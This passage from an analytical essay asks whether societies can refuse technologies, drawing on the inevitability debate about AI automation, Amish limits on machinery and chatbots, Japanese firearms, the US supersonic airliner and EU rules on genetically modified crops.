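Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) combine the two arguments in *The future of AI is already written*, written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, so AI that fully replaces human workers is coming. They think people should welcome it because it will bring abundance and new medical cures.

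Part of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years of separation.

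These examples suggest that the world would have had telephones without Bell, but they do not show that every society had to use them the same way. The Amish and Mennonites of Lancaster County later made different rules about them. The economist Matt Clancy reviews the evidence on technological inevitability and finds reasons to believe both sides. Some inventions get an early lead by accident and keep it because success attracts more investment. But if only a few designs work well, inventors may reach them by many different routes.

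Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of whether a technology can be controlled, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them. They also point to two controls that failed, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century and American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s.

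The last two examples are poor evidence about screening, because keeping a technology from people who want it is a different task from persuading a society to give something up, and probably a harder one. Britain was using the machines itself and wanted to stop foreigners from getting them. The American government likewise had strong encryption and wanted to keep it from others.

Human cloning is the counterexample Barnett and colleagues take most seriously. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a large advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. That is reasonable, but it leaves them claiming only that societies cannot permanently forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, although they may be able to delay or regulate it. A 30-year delay could matter a great deal to the people who live through it.

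Luke Drago answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. He names their view after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport, though handcarts would have needed no draught animals. This is good evidence that a society can pass over a useful invention, but weaker evidence that it can do so under competitive pressure, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts.

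Drago's best objection is that Barnett and colleagues have made their theory impossible to disprove, because if a society refuses a technology, they can always say that the technology was not decisive or that not enough time has passed. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to say beforehand which technologies offer an overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues do this for AI by predicting that any nation that refuses it will quickly fall far behind.

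Drago himself proposes developing a better alternative before the unwanted technology takes over. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years while it was too expensive to compete, and it can now match fossil fuels on price. He wants similar support for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. In 2025 he thought such tools were more useful than autonomous agents, which were still unreliable. That advantage has shrunk, since by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In making this proposal, Drago also accepts much of Dafoe's theory, because he relies on making the preferred technology competitive instead of asking people to refuse the other one and put up with the disadvantages.

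Drago also rejects the idea that inevitability excuses the people who speed up automation. He quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. Mechanize expects governments to share the wealth so that people can live well without wages. But if that takes time to arrange, it matters when full automation arrives, and companies say they can bring that date forward. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that although humanity may be bad at acting together now, that could change, and a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies.

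### Technologies that nobody built

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected examples of societies delaying or abandoning technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got beyond planning. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and most of the countries that considered or started nuclear weapons programmes abandoned them. Maas said in an online comment that he had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more study.

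Maas thinks that even a long list understates how often people hold back. The weapons that governments built are well known, but a cancelled project may survive only in a footnote or a closed archive. Other ideas may have been abandoned so early that nobody now realises they were ever possible. Historians can also misread a deliberate refusal by assuming that the project could never have worked and that its sponsors would have pursued it if it could.

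The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, and critics suspect that some of Maas's cases involve it. He attributes the decline of the electric car in the early 20th century to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring. Some readers replied that batteries were too weak until lithium-ion cells improved many decades later. The two explanations overlap, since short range contributed to the electric car's image, and more sales might have funded better batteries. But poor batteries would have been a serious handicap whatever drivers thought about masculinity. Maas himself says that nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of their cost as well as their risks.

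Another of his cases supports Thierer's argument better than it supports restraint. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, so the country lost the benefit without anyone having weighed the technology and rejected it.

The collection therefore shows that people don't always build whatever they can, but not how often refusals last when rivals adopt the technology. Estimating that would require counting failed refusals as well as successful ones, and excluding technologies that did not work or that no competitor was using. Three powers all abandoned radioactive dust, for example, so none of them had to face an enemy that had it.

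AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up by not pursuing certain technologies. It values geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But a country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals, so it gains much less of an advantage over them than it would from a better weapon or a cheaper workforce.

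Maas does not expect restraint to be easy with AI. Several of the abandoned projects needed years of spending before producing anything useful, and a single institution often controlled the work, so one decision could end it. AI developers can sell each intermediate model, and many companies and governments are developing AI.

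## Did Amish limits survive economic competition?

Several of the abandoned technologies that Maas collected, such as radioactive dust, were never used by a rival, but the Amish have had rivals for a century. Their neighbours farm with large tractors, deliver by truck and sell online, often in the same markets for milk, furniture and building work. If competition always forces people to adopt what others use or disappear, a century should have been long enough for one or the other to happen to the Amish.

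### Population and large families

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish in 3,285 congregations in June 2026, up from about 318,390 people in 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults.

The Amish have survived and their population is growing, but large families account for much of the growth. Cory Anderson, a population researcher interviewed by Penn State, found that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, compared with 1.5 for American women generally. A population roughly keeps its size if each woman has 2.1 children who remain in it, so the Amish could lose nearly two-thirds of their young people without shrinking. Growth alone therefore does not show that the technology limits are harmless.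 The retention rate is better evidence, since young Amish people can see what their neighbours own and most still join.

The way researchers count the Amish also makes Amish limits on technology look more durable than they are. The profile includes only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so a congregation that accepts cars, as the Beachy Amish did, drops out of the figures. A fairer measure would be how many of the congregations that refused the car in 1920 still refuse it.

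### Refusals that stayed and refusals that bent

The groups that remain have kept their bans on owning cars and televisions and on connecting homes to the grid. Competition put hardly any pressure on the television ban, because a furniture maker doesn't lose customers by not owning a television. It put much more pressure on the other two, and the churches responded by allowing substitutes. *Book Researches Amish Culture's Influence On Transition* (Good, 1995) reports that church leaders had come to tolerate telephones, forklifts, inverters and hydraulic power in businesses, though not in the house.

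| | What most churches still refuse | What many came to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Owning and driving them | Hired rides |
| Electricity | Connecting the home to the grid | Diesel engines, batteries, solar panels |
| Television | Any use | Nothing |
| Telephones | A telephone in the house | Shared booths, shop telephones, some mobile phones |
| Factory jobs | Little, in settlements short of land | Wage work for non-Amish employers |

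The last row shows the clearest retreat, from the ban on factory work. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, note that a church would once have excommunicated a member for working in a factory. They studied the Geauga settlement in north-east Ohio, where by 1993 a third of Amish men worked in factories or the lumber industry.

The Amish and similar churches, known as the Plain people, still disagree about computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who builds computers for them. His machines don't use Windows and run free programs for office work, design and planning trips. He guesses he sells 400 a year. When he first showed one at an annual trade fair in Lancaster County, people lined up to see it, but some communities banned it for being too much like an ordinary computer.

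### Milk

Dairy farmers cannot easily avoid what buyers demand, because milk spoils within days. Buyers wanted chilled milk, so farmers adopted large tanks with an agitator, which stirs the milk to keep its temperature even. Non-Amish farmers plugged these tanks into the grid. The Lancaster churches accepted the tanks but still refused the grid, so their farmers powered the equipment with diesel engines. The churches also accepted milking machines, which Amish America's *The Amish Dairy* credits with helping the settlement keep a relatively high share of its dairies.

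Stricter churches refused the equipment and accepted a lower price. Their farmers milk by hand and ship the milk in cans. This milk usually sells as Grade B, which processors may turn into cheese but not bottle for drinking. Amish America's *Amish Push Back Against Low Milk Prices With Cheese Factory* describes a settlement that apparently forbids milk agitators and backed its own cheese plant, which had begun to steady the farmers' monthly income.

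This market can disappear quickly. In November 2018 a Wisconsin cheese company told about a dozen Amish farmers that it would stop buying their milk in January. Its new supplier, a cooperative, accepted neither Grade B nor Amish milk. In a newspaper report republished by The Bullvine, a dairy news site, the cooperative's manager gave several reasons: lower-grade milk might contaminate the rest, there had been quality problems before, some customers refused Amish milk, and the farmers did not want trucks to come on Sundays. The Bullvine later reported that the farmers formed a cooperative with six other Amish farms and sold their milk to a plant in another town.

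The Amish farmers' limits on technology made them easier to drop but did not cause the wider dairy crisis. About 700 Wisconsin dairy farms closed that year, in a state where most dairy farmers were not Amish. Farmers were also struggling in Lancaster County, where churches had allowed the modern equipment. Associated Press' *Under pressure, Amish farmers begin to exit dairy business* (2017) describes Elmer Petersheim, who had invested heavily in cows and machinery and was in debt after milk prices had been low in seven of the previous eight years. Other farmers in the county were selling their herds or growing vegetables and tobacco instead. The compromise on cooling had let farmers there keep selling drinking milk, which left them exposed to its price.

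Amish dairies have nevertheless become a larger share of those that remain, although their output has not kept pace with the industry's. In the early 2000s they were 5 to 7 percent of Wisconsin's dairy farms, according to SARE's *Final Report for GNC04-027*. By 2018 the editor of a dairy newsletter estimated that 12,000 of the country's 40,000 dairy farms, or 30 percent, were Amish. They produce far less than 30 percent of the milk. If each had 20 cows, a typical size, the 12,000 farms would have as many cows as 80 farms with 3,000 each.

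### From farms to shops

Elizabethtown College's *Occupations* (2013) calls the move out of farming the biggest change in Amish society in the last century. Until the 1960s most Amish people lived on family farms, but in some communities fewer than 10 percent of households now get their main income from farming. The timing and extent varied a good deal. In Geauga, the share of male household heads who farmed fell from 31 percent in 1973 to 17 percent in 1993. Choy's *Religion and the Family* (2016) reports that about half the children in a 1988 sample from Holmes County had a father who farmed.

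The share of Amish who farmed fell, and a shortage of land explains this better than their refusal of modern machinery does. About 14 farms came up for sale in Lancaster County each year in the mid-1990s, while 200 Amish couples married and set up house. A farmer in Geauga needed 40 to 60 acres, whereas a wage worker needed only two to four acres of grazing for his horses. The number of Amish farmers in Geauga rose slightly, from 260 to 269, but the rest of the Amish population grew much faster.

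Amish farmers were also buying land from people with better machines. Alongside Good's article, the newspaper printed the sociologist Conrad Kanagy's study of 1,092 farm sales in Lancaster County between 1984 and 1994. Traditional Plain groups, most of whose members drove buggies, gained 154 farms overall, including 49 from Mennonites and Brethren who drove cars and embraced technology. This is the opposite of what Dafoe's theory predicts, which is that refusers will gradually lose resources to adopters.

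This shows how a group can compete without matching its rivals' productivity. Amish families used their own labour, started businesses with little debt and spent very little on themselves. One man said he could live on $10,000 with six children. A family that needs less income can pay more for land, even if it earns less from that land than its rivals would. This does not refute Dafoe, however, because a neighbour who sells a farm may be moving to a better-paid job.

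The same habits helped their businesses. Few Amish firms existed before the 1970s, but by 1995 there were almost a thousand in the Lancaster area, many of them part-time or seasonal. Good reports a survey in which only 4 percent of Amish businesses failed, compared with 63 percent of new American businesses within six years. The Amish figure has no stated period, so the gap may be smaller than it appears. If 4 percent failed each year, about 22 percent would fail within six years, still much lower than 63 percent.

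The comparison may also undercount failures. A family that closes a quilt business in the spare room may not call it a failure, and a survey of working businesses misses those that have already closed. Amish owners also tend to enter trades that suit small workshops, so a fair comparison would match them with non-Amish firms of the same size in the same trades. The figures still make it hard to argue that the technology limits ruined Amish businesses, but they don't show that the limits helped.

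Leaving the farm did not drive young people out of the church in Geauga. About 30 percent of children born between 1928 and 1937 left, compared with only about 5 percent of those born between 1958 and 1967, although far more of the later group had grown up with a father who worked for wages. Greksa and Korbin contrast this with Lancaster, where moving away from farming was associated with more departures. Choy likewise found that farmers' children in Holmes County were about 8 percentage points less likely to leave than other children with similarly wealthy parents. Growing up on a farm may help keep a child in the church, even though the church can thrive with few farmers.

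Whether the limits achieved their aim is harder to assess than whether the churches kept their members. Amish churches refused the car partly to keep families together, but by 1993 about 60 percent of the men in Geauga worked in factories, lumber or construction, all of which took them away from home. Although the churches kept the ban on cars, families lost much of the daily contact it was meant to protect. Home workshops preserve more of that contact, which is one reason some families chose them over factories.

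### Workarounds in northern Indiana

Ems interviewed five Amish men in northern Indiana, who between them had interests in eight businesses, and found two kinds of workaround for this conflict. An owner could use a technology with limits attached, or have a trusted outsider use it for him.

One of the men, whom she calls Amos, co-owned a large shop that sold clothing, fabric and souvenirs. As it grew, the owners lost track of their stock and what it had cost. They charged too little and lost $200,000. Amos suggested tracking sales on a computer that could not connect to the internet. He was unsure whether this was religiously right and how his partners would react, but they were relieved and agreed at once. The partners later considered bringing in a non-Amish majority owner so that they could use more technology.

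Outsiders already built websites, handled online banking, filed taxes and placed advertisements for these businesses. Amos thought this arrangement made it harder to misuse the technology, just as his Amish clothes made it harder to go to places where he should not be. He had a point, since a man who must ask someone else to go online is unlikely to browse for hours. But the outsider can still put the business in competition with other online shops, so the arrangement does more to limit the owner's internet use than to shield the community from market pressure.

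Limits on use held up less well. Four of the five men had mobile phones, which one church leader was willing to accept as tools for work. In one home, though, Ems saw a phone charger attached to a car battery beside the couple's bed, about five feet from their baby's crib. The Amish had kept telephones out of the house for decades to protect this part of family life.

All five men were also ministers, deacons or bishops. Those roles may have made them unusually careful about the rules, but the people responsible for upholding the limits also had a financial interest in relaxing them. Owners who felt no need for new technology, or whose businesses had closed for lack of it, might have told her something different.

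Some owners do well without the workarounds. Nolt describes a successful Amish inventor who held patents and ran a shop full of state-of-the-art machining equipment, but did not want cell phones. We can't generalize from him to shops that depend on quick replies to customers, but his case shows that competition puts more pressure on businesses to adopt some technologies than others.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

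Generative AI has entered Amish life mostly through business. When Erik German visited Holmes County for *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, he met members of the Wengerd family who used chatbots at work. Amish users in the county have AI write emails to clients, review contracts, make spreadsheets and track production figures. Ian Wengerd, a metal fabricator, began testing ChatGPT soon after its release and gradually decided it "could actually be a good thing."

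His cousin Daniel, a minister who helped make his congregation's rules on devices, used ChatGPT for a personal task rather than for business when he had it help him write a Valentine's note to his wife. She noticed immediately because the note was too eloquent, and the family now jokes about it. Daniel insists that the community is "not just opening the door to anything."

None of the people German interviewed used a smartphone, and Harrison Dupré reports that their internet access was heavily filtered and almost entirely confined to work. Confining access to the workplace may restrain their use more than the filter does. A filter can block a pornographic site, but it would probably let through a polite chatbot that can write a sermon or keep a lonely person company.

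The number of users is still small. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI, which puts the ceiling at about 2,000 people. The blog Amish America points out that these estimates may not account for young people, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than most adults. In a comment on the blog's article, a reader who said she was Amish wrote that telephoning a chatbot was "unheard of for me."

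The churches have therefore neither accepted nor refused AI as a group. In German's account, business owners are trying it first, including at least one minister. This resembles the early stage of earlier Amish trials.

### What the limits cost

Choy, an economist, offers an unflattering explanation of why the Amish keep limits that lower their earnings. In his model, parents want their grown children to care for them, but the children could spend that time earning wages. Threatening to disinherit a neglectful child does not work, because the children know their parents love them and would probably leave them the money anyway.

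The church helps parents by limiting machinery and schooling, which reduces what members can earn, so a child gives up less income by spending an afternoon with his mother. It also pressures parents to disinherit any child who leaves. Neighbours can see whether a son is still Amish, but not how well he looks after his parents.

A child in the model compares life inside and outside the church. Let *w* be the wage inside, *W* the higher wage outside, *y* the parents' wealth and *p* the cost to the child of being shunned. If *v* is the child's wellbeing, which depends on his wage and his parents' wealth, he stays when

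*v*(*w*, *y*) ≥ *v*(*W*, 0) − *p*.

The zero means a child who leaves inherits nothing, so a child should be more likely to stay if his parents are rich or his church shuns people strictly.

To test this, Choy matched Amish directories for the Holmes County settlement with property-tax records. Of 3,611 children aged 8 to 16 in 1988, about 15 percent had left the church by 2010. Children whose parents owned more valuable buildings left less often. Choy says doubling the value reduced the chance of leaving by 5 percentage points, although his coefficient implies about 3.6 points if he used natural logarithms, as economists usually do.

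The differences between branches were much larger. The Andy Weaver Amish, a strict group, permanently shun anyone who leaves. The Old Order decides case by case, and the New Order does not shun people who join another church it considers faithful to the Bible. Compared with Andy Weaver children, Old Order children were about 8 percentage points more likely to leave and New Order children about 29 points more likely, after allowing for wealth, occupation, age and sex.

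Choy concludes that the limits strengthen family ties but reduce welfare, compared with a world in which parents and children could make binding agreements about care and inheritance. In that world, both could be better off because the child could earn the higher wage and still provide the care. No Amish family has that option, so abolishing the limits would not necessarily make everyone better off. In the model, some children would gain, but parents might lose the care they wanted.

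The Amish households in Choy's sample did not look obviously poor. The median value of the buildings they owned was $60,729, almost the same as the $60,957 median for an Ohio home. But many of these households farmed, so their buildings probably included barns. The children in the sample also had nearly eight siblings on average, so the Amish may have owned about as much per household as other Ohioans but much less per person. Choy had no record of their mortgages.

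Another possible explanation for the finding about rich parents is that their children stay because they expect to take over a good farm or business, whether or not anyone threatens to disinherit them. Choy thinks it implausible that money or skills could earn more inside the church than outside, given its limits. But Amish owners can draw on family labour, interest-free loans from other members and a good reputation with customers, so membership may be worth more to someone with a business than his model allows.

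### Help from outsiders

Critics can object that Amish limits last only because other people don't follow them. Many Amish parents rely on children who have left the church to run errands by car, according to Choy. Hoover's computers run on free programs that outsiders wrote. Anderson puts Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, slightly above the American average, and this is presumably due in part to modern hospitals. The furniture workshops and souvenir shops also need customers with more money to spend than most Amish families have.

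Much of this is ordinary trade. The Amish pay their drivers and sell things other people want. Most Americans also depend on medicines and software they did not create, and nobody thinks that makes their way of life a sham. The objection is much stronger when it concerns protection the Amish could not buy. The state defends them and exempts them from some of its laws.

The best-known exemption came from *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed the Amish to end their children's schooling earlier than state law required. Amish children finish school at about 14, and without a high-school education they would find it harder to get a well-paid job outside the community. The ruling could therefore be helping the Amish keep their young people, but the record in Geauga suggests that it was not the main cause. People born there between 1938 and 1947 were already leaving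 at little more than half the rate of those born in the previous decade, and the youngest were about 25 when the Court ruled.

The exemption from Social Security, the federal pension system, may matter more. Choy's model implies that members would have less reason to keep the limits if elderly parents depended less on their children. He suggests that public support in old age could speed up assimilation. If so, the government helps preserve Amish customs through this exemption.

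The Amish record is still relevant to other minorities that want to refuse a technology, provided the state tolerates them and their neighbours will trade with them. But it is a poor guide for a whole country, which has no higher government to defend it or grant it exemptions.

### Hutterites and ultra-Orthodox Jews

The Hutterites, who share the Amish's Anabaptist origins and live mostly in western Canada, chose almost the opposite economic limits. They live in farming colonies of 70 to 150 people and own property in common. They drive cars and run their farms with computerised equipment, but they restrict television. Some finish high school and go to university.

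Choy uses this contrast to argue that religious dislike of machinery cannot explain the Amish limits. A Hutterite who works more efficiently enriches the whole colony, so the colony has no reason to slow him down. An Amish man who works longer hours may neglect his family. The argument fits both groups, but a comparison of two cases cannot rule out that the two churches interpret similar theology differently.

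The Hutterites show that a community can refuse entertainment while using the latest machinery to compete. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews make a similar division, though they live mainly in cities and use cars and electricity freely. The Hasidic smartphone restrictions that KOTA Radio reconsidered are part of this tradition. In Israel, a rabbinical committee certifies "kosher" phones that can make calls but cannot browse the internet. Like Hoover's computers, these phones let members keep a useful capability without trusting each person to ignore the rest. Such products are worth selling only if the group has enough customers. Chatbots may also be harder to separate into acceptable and unacceptable parts.

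### Strict churches keep more of their children

The strictest Amish churches lose the smallest share of their children, which suggests that the technology limits were not driving people away. In Ohio in 2005, the Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 percent of their children, the Old Order 86 percent and the New Order 60 percent, according to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*. Nationally, MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 percent of children in more traditional families leave, compared with about half in the most progressive.

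These figures are strong evidence against the idea that young people will abandon any church that denies them modern technology. They do not show that the limits themselves keep people in, because the strictest churches in Ohio also shun most severely. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who has studied the Amish for decades, suggests two other reasons. Conservative families live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem intimidating, while progressive families already live much like their neighbours, so leaving would change their lives less. More liberal churches may also attract families who were already drifting away.

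Researchers could separate the effects of shunning from those of technology limits by comparing churches that treat leavers alike but allow different machines. They could start with the Lancaster churches and the Andy Weaver Amish, which recognise each other as sister churches because they agree about shunning, although Lancaster allows more modern technology. If both keep about the same share of their children, shunning probably matters more than the limits. If Lancaster keeps a much smaller share, the limits may help keep children in the church, though researchers would still have to allow for Lancaster's tourists and expensive land.

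A better study would record when each congregation changed a rule, then compare the changes in retention, income and working hours that followed with those in similar congregations that kept the rule. It would include churches that accepted the car and so are no longer counted as Amish. It would also follow the people who left, because only their earnings can show how much income the others gave up by staying. Researchers could begin such a study with chatbots in Holmes County, while most of the settlement has yet to try one.

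## Did governments that refused a technology keep refusing it?

Unlike the Amish, national governments have no higher government to protect them, but several have still refused technologies that other countries went on to use. The pressure they faced ranged from foreign warships to drug companies' threats to invest elsewhere.

### Firearms in Japan

People who think a country can give up a decisive weapon often cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese went back to the sword after 1637 and hardly used guns for more than 200 years. The story appealed to people, according to Kirkus Reviews, because it seemed to be the one time in history that people had turned back the clock. Watt (1979),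 in *A Giant Step Back*, doubted Perrin's further claim that Japan had shown a country could prosper without economic growth, but did not dispute the story about guns.

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out evidence from historians of Japan that ordinary villagers owned guns throughout the period. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was unifying the country, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. His officials were mainly concerned with who wore swords in public, because a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior. Farmers kept guns to shoot boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. In 1687, farmers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one lord confiscated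 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his replacement gave them back within about a year.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted what people did with guns. An ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to use them in disputes over land or water, on pain of death for everyone in the village. Lords and farmers also seem to have agreed informally not to shoot at each other, and farmers who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. Villages did much of the daily supervision, and one refused to let a man keep using his gun for another year because it considered him selfish. These limits worked fairly well until the 19th century, when more landless outlaws obtained guns illegally. They are a good example of a society restricting how a device is used without giving it up.

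Perrin's claim about military technology is better supported. According to an essay on the Nippon Foundation's website, the development of firearms in Japan stopped under the Tokugawa. But the civil wars had ended and no foreign army was threatening the country, so its rulers had little reason to pay for better guns. That changed when American warships under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. The domains hurried to improve their weapons, and after Japan opened its ports the following year, they rushed to buy foreign ones. Dafoe's theory of military competition predicts this kind of reversal, but the case is weak evidence that competition makes governments abandon refusals, because the shoguns had probably never refused better guns.

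Japan's strict modern gun laws originated separately, under the Allied occupation after the Second World War. The occupation ordered the government to disarm the population, over the objections of Japanese officials who said the police already had civilian guns under control. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had confiscated about 396,000 rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords. An ordinance that June banned most private ownership, and Japan kept the ban after it regained independence in 1952. This refusal has lasted about 80 years, but it has faced hardly any competitive pressure. Having fewer guns doesn't put Japanese civilians at a disadvantage to American civilians, and Japan's armed forces and its American ally have plenty of guns.

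### The American supersonic airliner

Supersonic airliners put a country's prestige and one of its leading industries at stake, though not its survival. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. In June 1963, a day after Pan American World Airways announced it was taking options on Concorde, President Kennedy committed the United States to building a better aircraft, with the government paying most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract. Its design was to carry well over 200 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, while Concorde carried about 100 at twice the speed of sound.

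Supporters in Congress warned that foreign manufacturers would take over the market and that the United States would lose jobs and exports. Opponents, led in the Senate by William Proxmire, objected to spending public money on a commercial product, and to airport noise, possible damage to the upper atmosphere and the sonic boom, the thunder-like noise heard on the ground along a supersonic aircraft's path. Both houses voted in March 1971 to stop the funding, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. The House reversed its vote in May, but the Senate did not.

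The rivals went ahead and did badly. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Concorde flew them from 1976 until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they put just 14 into service. British and French taxpayers paid for its development and got very little of the money back. Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its 747, which was much slower but could carry several times as many people.

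The refusal did cause losses. The government had already spent close to $1 billion, and Boeing laid off thousands of workers around Seattle, where many people had already lost their jobs in a slump in airline orders. Travellers also lost whatever they would have gained from faster flights, a kind of loss that Thierer says nobody counts. Boeing's aircraft might have sold better than Concorde because it had more seats to share the cost of a flight. But it would have burned far more fuel per passenger than a 747, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Members of Congress could not have foreseen that in 1971, so they were partly lucky that the country gave up so little by refusing.

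The size of the American market also helped. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, which prevented Concorde from crossing the United States at full speed. Because the United States controlled routes that any supersonic airline would have wanted, it could reduce the technology's value to its rivals more than most countries can when they refuse a technology.

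No American supersonic airliner has carried passengers since the vote, although NASA paid for research on one in the 1990s. The vote resembled the Swedish parliament's early refusal to fund railways, because it left Boeing free to build the aircraft with its own money. The overland ban went further and outlasted Concorde. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation agency to lift it, a few months after an American company, Boom Supersonic, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. If quiet supersonic flight proves practical, lifting the ban would be consistent with the original objection to noise.

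### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments have refused most genetically modified crops for more than 25 years, while other countries planted them widely and, for part of that time, took Europe to court. Scientists have changed the DNA of these crops in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. European law requires a separate application for each crop, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) describes the two stages of approval. Scientists first assess the risks to health and the environment (technology assessment), and European and national authorities then decide whether to allow the product (screening).

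Europe approved an insect-resistant corn called MON810 on April 22, 1998. It protects against a caterpillar called the corn borer and is the type that Kelly's Amish farmers liked so much. Approvals stopped soon afterwards. No European institution formally adopted a moratorium, but in June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until Europe had rules for labelling and tracing the products.

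The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003 that Europe had stopped approving biotech products. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), they dated the halt from October 1998, while the European side denied that there had been one. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that a general halt had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. The panel also faulted several national bans on products that Europe had already approved, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

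The ruling left Europe free to refuse crops on the basis of a risk assessment. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, notes that the panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether Europe's approval system was lawful. Europe had broken its obligations by failing to reach decisions, and it could comply by reaching them.

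Europe had already started approving products again in 2004. The complaint may have sped this up, but Europe had also passed the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) reports that Canada and Argentina eventually settled in return for regular talks. The United States asked in January 2008 for permission to retaliate, agreed the next month to suspend the proceedings, and still lists the dispute as pending. Trade pressure therefore seems to have helped restart approvals without getting many of the crops into European fields.

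### Opting out of growing

The 2015 directive gave national governments a way to refuse a crop without claiming to have found a new danger. While an application is under review, a government can ask for all or part of its territory to be left out of the approval. The company has 30 days to object, and if it doesn't, the authorities exclude the territory. After a crop is approved, a government can still ban growing it for reasons such as land use, effects on rural livelihoods or cultural traditions. These reasons are closer to those of the Amish than to those of a safety regulator. The directive covers only growing, so a government cannot use it to keep out imports.

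Seventeen countries and four regions in two others used the opt-out procedure in 2015, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. The company behind MON810, a GM corn, accepted all the requests, perhaps because it was giving up very few sales. Ireland did not opt out, and a spokesman quoted in NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* said it had no need to ban a crop that nobody there would grow. Romania also declined to opt out, and its agriculture minister said farmers there grew the corn on a very small area.

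By 2024, Spain and Portugal were the only European countries where farmers still grew MON810, a genetically modified corn that protects against borers. Anses' *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), from the French food safety agency, reports that they grew it on 70,317 hectares that year, 69,411 of them in Spain. Genetically modified crops covered 216 million hectares worldwide in 2025, about 3,000 times as much, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). The bans cannot explain all of this difference, since farmers in Romania gave up the corn without one. The corn is less useful where borers do less damage, and farmers also have to find buyers for it.

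Europe mostly refuses to grow genetically modified crops but continues to import them. In *Spain*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Guerrero (2025) calls the country a major consumer of genetically modified feed ingredients, and the European Union regularly approves more crops for import. The arrangement resembles the Amish practice of hiring a driver instead of owning a car. If the aim is to protect the European countryside from the crops, the arrangement does so, and it spares livestock farmers the cost of giving up cheap imported feed. It does much less for people who object to genetic modification wherever it happens.

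### The new rules for gene editing

Newer methods such as CRISPR can make small changes to a plant's DNA without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these methods fell under the old law. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, negotiators reached a deal in December 2025, and Parliament approved it on June 17, 2026. The Commission says the new regulation will apply from July 17, 2028.

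The new EU law divides edited plants into two categories (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Category 1 is for plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, farmers can grow them much like any other crop, and only the seed needs a label. Category 2 is for plants with larger changes. These still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and national governments can still forbid farmers to grow them. Any plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide goes into category 2, however small the change. Crops with genes from other species, such as MON810, stay under the old law.

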